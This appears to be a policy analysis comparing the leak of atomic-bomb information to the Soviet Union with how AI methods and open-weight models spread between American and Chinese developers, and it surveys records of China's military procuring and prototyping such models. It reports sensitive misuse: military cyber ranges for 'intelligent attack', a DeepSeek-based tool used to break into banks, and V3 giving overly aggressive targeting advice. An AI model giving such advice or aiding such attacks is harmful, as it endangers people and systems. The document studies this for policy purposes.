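The army's first printing of the Smyth Report mentioned that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford. Fission produces a form of xenon that absorbs neutrons, and as it builds up it can shut a reactor down. The Hanford reactors kept running only because their builders had allowed room for extra uranium. Someone removed the sentence about poisoning from the edition that Princeton University Press published in September. The deletion drew the Russian translators'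 attention to the sentence, and they restored it in their edition, which otherwise followed the Princeton text.

The warning concerned a task that could delay the whole project, because Soviet designers had to wait for plutonium. Without the warning, they might have built a production reactor with too little spare capacity and lost months changing it. Their small experimental reactor was too weak to reveal the problem clearly. But they also possessed stolen American reports on reactors, which may have contained the same warning.

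Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, called the release of the Smyth Report "a serious breach of security" in 1947. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who helped found the French atomic programme, thought the details "invaluable for any country launching into atomic work" because they showed which approaches could succeed. He still considered publication wise, since complete silence would have encouraged leaks. In its review of Holloway's history, The New York Review of Books credits both secret and public information with helping Soviet scientists choose among methods.

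The Smyth Report probably saved the Soviet Union less time than it would have saved a country without spies. Moscow had received Fuchs's description of the bomb two months before the report came out, and papers its spies had stolen already covered the main methods of producing fissile material.

### Knowing that a bomb works

The explosions over Japan revealed some facts that censorship could not hide. According to Fourmilab (2019), a personal website, they showed that a fast chain reaction could produce a large explosion, that an industrial country could make enough fissile material, and that the finished weapon was small enough for an aircraft to carry. The Americans had known none of this when they began work on the bomb.

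Even with good spies, the Soviet government learned something from Hiroshima. Before the first American test, Soviet agents had reported an expected yield of 5 kilotons, according to the interview with Holloway published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The actual yield was about 20 kilotons. In May 1945, Kurchatov and Beria had asked for only about 400 more people for the laboratory over the next year. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's first priority.

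Soviet physicists already believed that an atomic bomb could be built, but they lacked uranium, factories and workers. Proof that the bomb worked mattered mainly because it persuaded the Soviet government to spend much more on the project. Hiroshima may have brought the Soviet test forward by more than the Smyth Report did, though nobody can say when Stalin would have acted if the Americans had tested a bomb and never used it.

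### How AI methods spread

For years, AI researchers published most of their methods within weeks of finding them, often with the code. The best-known example is the *transformer*, the design behind almost all large language models. It lets a model compare each word of a passage directly with the others, so training can process many words at once. Google researchers published it in June 2017. OpenAI used it for its first GPT model a year later, and the Chinese company Baidu used it for its ERNIE model in spring 2019.

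*Mixture-of-experts* designs spread less directly. They divide parts of a model into many small networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token, as DeepSeek's R1 does. Google published an influential version in 2017 and a simpler one in January 2021. The existing software for very large models of this kind depended on Google's chips, so researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote a system for ordinary chips. In June 2021, a Beijing institute announced a model with 1.75 trillion parameters.

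Mixture-of-experts became standard only years after publication. DeepSeek published a version with more and smaller experts in January 2024 and used it in its V3 model that December. Meta, whose earlier models were conventional, adopted the method for Llama 4 in April 2025, eight years after Google's first well-known paper on it. A published method saves developers time only once they have a use for it and engineers who can make it work.

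In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model to reason at length before answering, but did not publish how it was trained. OpenAI said that it had used reinforcement learning and that results improved with more training and more time to reason, but it hid the model's full reasoning. DeepSeek previewed a similar model ten weeks later. In January 2025 it released R1 with its weights and a paper explaining the method, and Moonshot described its own version the same day. OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, said DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. Because OpenAI had no reason to flatter a competitor, his statement is good evidence that DeepSeek rediscovered those ideas, though distillation may also have helped.

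| Method | First public sign | Adoption by a rival | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google paper, June 2017 | OpenAI's GPT, June 2018 | 12 months |
| Simplified mixture-of-experts | Google paper, January 2021 | Beijing institute's model, June 2021 | 5 months |
| Predicting several tokens at once | Meta paper, April 2024 | DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 8 months |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | OpenAI's o1, September 2024, method secret | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

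The method that OpenAI kept secret has the shortest interval in the table, but that does not mean secrecy was useless, because the table counts from when the public first saw o1. Press reports had described an OpenAI project on reasoning in November 2023, fourteen months before DeepSeek caught up. Like the bombing of Hiroshima, the release of o1 also showed rivals that a line of research they were already exploring could work. Once DeepSeek published its method, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, needed only days to reproduce part of the effect in a small model, using a simple number game and about $30.

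The four examples were chosen because rivals adopted them, so they cannot show how quickly methods typically spread. Many published methods never spread, and outsiders do not hear of secret methods that nobody has rediscovered.

### What open weights add to a paper

A follower that learns from a paper how to train a model still has to do the training, but one that downloads open weights gets the trained model. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time, not counting earlier experiments. A server with eight of the same chips would have needed about forty years. V3's weights take up roughly 700 gigabytes, so a follower with a connection of one gigabit a second can download them in about an hour and a half. It can then run the model on one server with eight large-memory chips.

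The recipient also gets skills that the developer could not fully describe. Many choices about data and training shape the weights, so the recipient benefits from those choices without knowing what they were.

A recipient of open weights is in much the same position as a thief with stolen weights, since open weights usually come without the training data or the complete training code. But the developer decides which model to publish and when, and may keep a better one. Open weights could save years for an armed force with few chips and little experience training models, but they save almost no time for a developer already at the frontier.

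The programming tool Cursor falls between these cases. In March 2026 its American maker acknowledged that its Composer 2 model had started from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. An employee said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model had gone into Kimi and the rest into Cursor's own training. Without Kimi, the company would have needed a third more compute than it spent. If its compute grew fourfold to tenfold a year, it would have had that much only about two months later. Kimi probably saved more time than that, because the company would also have had to build a team that could train a large model from scratch.

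### The flow in both directions

Like Cursor, other prominent American developers used Chinese open models in a series of launches, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao 2026), which argues that the dispute over distillation has hidden this. In October 2025 the head of Airbnb said that its customer-service system relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called fast and cheap. The Allen Institute for AI trained its entirely open Olmo 3 model with a variant of a reinforcement-learning method that DeepSeek had published in 2024.

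Chinese developers had taken at least as much from American research. DeepSeek's first language model closely followed the design of Meta's Llama. In late 2024 an American researcher, Keller Jordan, described online a method called Muon for adjusting a model's weights during training. Moonshot had tested a version of it on a medium-sized model by February 2025 and used it for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, in July.

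Moonshot found in its tests that Muon needed about half the compute of the usual method. By the calculation used earlier for distillation, halving the compute a developer needs is worth four to six months, though here the saving applies only to part of the work. But American companies could read the same description. If both sides adopt a method at once and their compute grows at the same rate, each gains the same number of months and the lag does not change. A published method shortens the lag only if the follower gains more from it than the leader does, for example because the leader was already using something similar in secret.

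### The case for and against publishing

Those who want to restrict publication emphasise that it cannot be undone. A company cannot recall a published paper or model any more than it can stolen weights, and anyone can then use it, including armed forces and criminals. The withheld carbon measurement suggests that even one published number can matter if it keeps a rival from pursuing the wrong approach.

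Their opponents reply that secrecy gains little time when several groups are working on the same problem. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its GPT-2 model because it feared misuse. By August two Brown University graduates had trained a close copy with about $50,000 of computing, and OpenAI released the original in November. The six months before the copy appeared may still have been enough for OpenAI's stated purpose of studying the risks first.

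Openness also speeds up the leader. Outside researchers find errors and improve methods, and the leader can later hire them for the skills they learn. Secrecy can slow a project down from within, as when Kurchatov's colleagues had to repeat experiments whose results he already knew. These invented figures show how a leader could gain from publishing even as its lead shrinks.

| Leader's policy | Leader reaches the goal | Follower reaches it | Lag |
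|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Month 24 | Month 31 | 7 months |
| Publication | Month 21 | Month 26 | 5 months |

A government would prefer publication here if it wants the capability soon, and secrecy if it mainly wants a long lead. The choice is easier for model weights, because releasing a finished model gives the follower a great deal at once, and the leader gets only later improvements in return.

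Szilard also told Fermi in 1939 that if the Americans stopped publishing and the French did not, the Americans would know Joliot's results but he would not know theirs. American AI companies have had roughly that advantage since DeepSeek and Moonshot began publishing detailed methods. The Chinese companies accept this partly because open models attract users and programmers who might not trust, or be able to buy, a closed Chinese service.

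### How far the laboratories have closed

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 in March 2023 gave the model's test scores but not its size, its data or how the company had trained it. The company cited competition as well as safety as reasons for withholding these details. Anthropic has never published the weights of its Claude models. Google, which had published the transformer, also became more careful about what it published. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying papers it considered strategic by six months.

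American companies still publish a good deal on safety, testing and how models work inside, and in August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, though they were weaker than its best. Chinese developers also hold some things back. Alibaba kept the weights of its largest Qwen model private in September 2025, and Moonshot removed hacking data before it published Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Chinese developers' lag has averaged about seven months since 2023, with no lasting increase. It should have grown if published American methods had been the main thing keeping them close. Distillation, hiring and China's own research may have replaced what the papers used to supply, or the unpublished methods may be less useful than their owners think. The lag might also have shrunk further if American companies had kept publishing, so the record rules out only a large and immediate effect from the cutback in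 publication.

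## Records of copied and open models reaching armed forces

American AI companies now publish less, but China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), can use whatever models Chinese companies release. PLA units were asking suppliers for systems built on DeepSeek within about two months of R1's release in January 2025. Public records also contain a few prototypes and trials, but no confirmed case of combat units routinely using such a model, so the fielding lag in AI is still mostly estimated.

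### Llama and other American models

In June 2024, researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities published a paper on ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence. They built it by fine-tuning Meta's open-weight Llama model on 100,000 records of military dialogue, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. Meta's terms forbade military use. Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) made the case widely known that November.

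Accounts differ on which version of Llama the researchers used. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) identifies it as Llama 2, which came out in July 2023, eleven months before the paper. Haver's *Artificial Eyes* (2025) calls it Llama 13B, which could also mean the first Llama, released in February 2023, sixteen months before the paper. In either case, Meta had already released Llama 3 when the paper appeared.

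ChatBIT was a prototype at most. According to Voice of Nigeria's *Chinese Researchers Develop Military AI Model Using Meta’s Llama*, the researchers did not say how they had measured its performance or whether anyone was using it. By Haver's account, they also thought existing language models made up too many facts to be used directly in intelligence work.

Chinese military researchers have copied closed American models too. Cheung describes a 2025 paper in which members of a PLA unit, possibly in the Rocket Force, trained small models on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The small models summarised computer code almost as well as GPT-3.5 did. OpenAI had released GPT-3.5 to the public in November 2022, more than two years before the paper was published, but much of that gap may be publication delay, since Cheung estimates that Chinese journals take one to two years to publish results.

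### Tenders after DeepSeek's release

Most of the dated requests come from two sources. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* is by McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who study PLA purchasing. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports the findings of two congressional committees.

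| Date | Buyer or maker | System |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | PLA | Z.ai's GLM models on a military office network |
| February 2025 | Norinco, a state arms maker | P60, a self-driving support vehicle that uses DeepSeek |
| March 2025 | Unit in Anhui province | Cyber range that works with DeepSeek |
| May 2025 | PLA laboratory | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for electromagnetic and infrared modelling with DeepSeek and Qwen |
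| August 2025 | PLA unit | DeepSeek system to translate, analyse flight paths and compare images |
| January 2026 | PLA | Servers for a command system, able to run DeepSeek and Qwen |
| May 2026 | PLA | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on a network without internet access |
| July 2026 | PLA | Cyber range with DeepSeek; separately, DeepSeek or Qwen for medical records |

Norinco showed the P60 less than six weeks after R1's release, which is too little time to design a vehicle. Its engineers must have either added R1 to a nearly finished vehicle or started with an earlier DeepSeek model. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, found that the PLA was already requesting DeepSeek's models in documents from 2023 and 2024, before R1 existed.

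The PLA laboratory that sought H100 chips in May 2025 wanted them to run a model it called DeepSeek-70B. This is almost certainly the model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama 3.3 on answers from R1. Meta, an American company, had released Llama 3.3 about five months earlier, in December 2024.

For most of the other models, the American contribution is harder to trace. Cheung cites an experiment in which Chinese researchers got models to answer without their usual self-descriptions. Qwen-Max's answers then identified it as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3's identified OpenAI as its creator. This suggests training on the outputs of American models, although a model can also learn such statements from conversations posted online.

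Security agencies moved at a similar pace. VOA (2025) reported in March that TopSec and QAX, two security companies that serve the Chinese government, had added DeepSeek to their products. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports that police forces were still mostly running pilots that October and used DeepSeek largely to draft documents.

### From tender to fielded system

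A tender shows only that a unit wants a system. A prototype shows that someone has built it, and a trial shows that soldiers or staff have tried it. A system is fielded when ordinary units use it routinely and in quantity.

Cheung and Lau counted dozens of PLA procurement documents naming DeepSeek over six months of 2025. Reuters reporters saw a dozen tenders for DeepSeek and one for Qwen, according to an investigation TechCentral published that October. These are small numbers for a purchasing platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts. They are also prominent in the PLA's other AI purchases, where CSET counted 764 contracts won by firms that reported no state ownership.

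Probasco and colleagues found that many of the AI requests they studied had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. They concluded that the PLA was probably buying trials and prototypes without expecting every one to succeed. They could not tell whether any had produced a system that the PLA adopted.

Some claims about the prototypes are doubtful. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. That is about 200 scenarios a second, far too many for a large language model to reason through, so a conventional simulation presumably did most of the assessment. The 48-hour figure also implies that human planners would spend only about 17 seconds on each scenario.

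There is some evidence of real use, mostly outside combat. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, described non-combat use of DeepSeek about two months after R1's release. A senior engineer who helped develop the J-15 and J-35 fighters said in May 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in aircraft research. Haver found a contractor that claimed to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek model for analysing public information, but contractors have a reason to exaggerate.

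| Stage | Public cases that name a commercial or derived model |
|---|---|
| Tender | Dozens in 2025, and at least four in 2026 |
| Prototype | At least four: ChatBIT, the copies of GPT-3.5, the P60 and the Xi'an planning system |
| Trial or limited use | About three: non-combat support, aircraft research and the contractor's claimed delivery |
| Fielded in quantity | None confirmed |

A tender may also produce nothing for a long time. The Anhui unit wanted its cyber range to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", and the July 2026 notice contains the same two phrases. If both notices belong to one project, the PLA was still trying to buy the range sixteen months after the first. It could equally have been buying a second range because the first one worked.

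### What the records miss

An engineer in a PLA unit can download an open-weight model without buying anything, so the first use may come before the first tender. Secret projects do not appear on public procurement platforms, and Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons among more than 9,000 documents. Most notices name a family of models rather than a version. A unit that asked for "DeepSeek" in July 2026, for example, might have wanted V4, released that spring, or R1, which was eighteen months old.

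Developers may help the military directly. The congressional committees reported, with "moderate confidence", that a cyber intelligence bureau of the PLA had a channel to Z.ai. They based this on several visits to the company's headquarters by people associated with the bureau, but did not report what the visitors discussed. In October 2026 SCSP had found documented state use of DeepSeek and Qwen but only indirect ties for Moonshot and MiniMax. The May 2026 request for all four, which the committees published a month later, shows how quickly such a list can go out of date.

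### The work that remains

A downloaded model has been trained on a great deal of published text but not on an army's own reports. Haver writes that researchers at the Academy of Military Science listed a shortage of military training data among their difficulties, partly because it is hard to train a model on state secrets. In a December 2024 patent application, a state-owned defence institute proposed training a model on five kinds of intelligence, from intercepted signals to reports by human sources. Such a model might repeat secrets to any user, so the PLA would have to guard it as closely as the secrets.

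The model also needs suitable chips inside a secure network. A server large enough for R1 fits in a headquarters but not in a small drone, and the distilled versions that would fit are worse at hard problems. Some PLA researchers prefer DeepSeek's V3 for small platforms, according to Cheung and Lau. But V3 has as many parameters as R1 and saves computing mainly by not reasoning at length before it answers. It also sometimes gave dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively.

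Engineers also have to adapt and retest software when they move it between Nvidia and Huawei chips. The PLA's contractors increasingly advertise servers with Huawei chips, but Reuters found 35 patent applications from military-linked universities that cited Nvidia's A100 and 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend.

Someone then has to connect the model to sensors and weapons. A language model works mainly with text, but a radar produces a stream of measurements and a missile accepts commands only in a fixed format. The connecting software has to translate between them and block orders that the model should never give.

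Chinese defence institutes that tested DeepSeek found that its response times varied, that they could not always reproduce results on a strained network, and that they had run too few tests for statistical confidence. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less often than about

3 / n.

Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 consecutive tests without a failure. A simulator might run them in days, but field exercises would take far longer. A new version of the model has to repeat at least some of the tests.

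Officers have to learn when to trust the system. Probasco and colleagues explain that PLA leaders hope AI will make up for officers' weak decision-making. But an officer who judges badly may not notice when the model is wrong. The PLA's newspaper has long maintained that AI cannot replace commanders. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) doubts that the PLA can keep to that position.

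### Adoption time and the model lag

American forces have been slow to adopt American models too. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a service that offered Google's Gemini to millions of staff, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). Gemini was then two years old and ChatGPT three, though the Air Force had opened an experimental chatbot in June 2024. Models were available for some secret work sooner. In November 2024 the defence software company Palantir announced it was offering Anthropic's Claude 3 models on a network approved for secret material, eight months after their release.

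Project Maven, an older American project, took longer to become permanent. It began in April 2017 and used AI to find objects in drone video. American forces in the Middle East were trying it by that December, but it did not become an established programme with its own long-term funding until 2023.

These intervals are at least as long as the four to eight months by which Chinese models trailed American ones in most 2026 measurements. The lag between the two armed forces therefore depends on how fast each adopts its own country's models:

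military lag = model lag + C − A,

where C and A are the months that the Chinese and American forces take from a model's release to its use. If a PLA unit issues a tender two months after a release and the supplier delivers six months later, C is eight months. The other figures in the table are invented, with a model lag of seven months throughout.

| Chinese adoption (C) | American adoption (A) | Position of the Chinese forces |
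|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 8 months | 7 months behind |
| 8 months | 12 months | 3 months behind |
| 8 months | 18 months | 3 months ahead |
| 18 months | 12 months | 13 months behind |

The follower could thus field a capability first while its models were still behind. The Soviet Union did much the same with the MiG-15, which was in squadrons 22 months after the prototype's first flight, before Britain fielded a fighter with the same engine. The CSET researchers think the PLA experiments faster. In a *Foreign Affairs* article reported by Hvylya, they write that American defence purchasing has long "moved at a glacial pace". But their evidence for the Chinese side is largely requests, which show that the PLA starts projects quickly, not that it finishes them quickly. The eight months also run only to a delivered prototype, and C would be much longer if measured to routine use.

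If secure servers or testing determine when an armed force can first deploy a model, getting the model three months earlier saves no time. Early access could save time on later upgrades, because once the network and connections exist, engineers can replace the model with a newer one. The May 2026 request for four families of models on one network suggests that the PLA wants to be able to do this.

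Hacking requires the least extra work because the target is another computer and the operators need no sensors or weapons. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks with a Chinese open-source tool that used a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee. The congressional committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA used DeepSeek. But a military hacking unit could start using a published model within days, so its fielding lag might be barely longer than the four-to-seven-month gap between the models in hacking tests.
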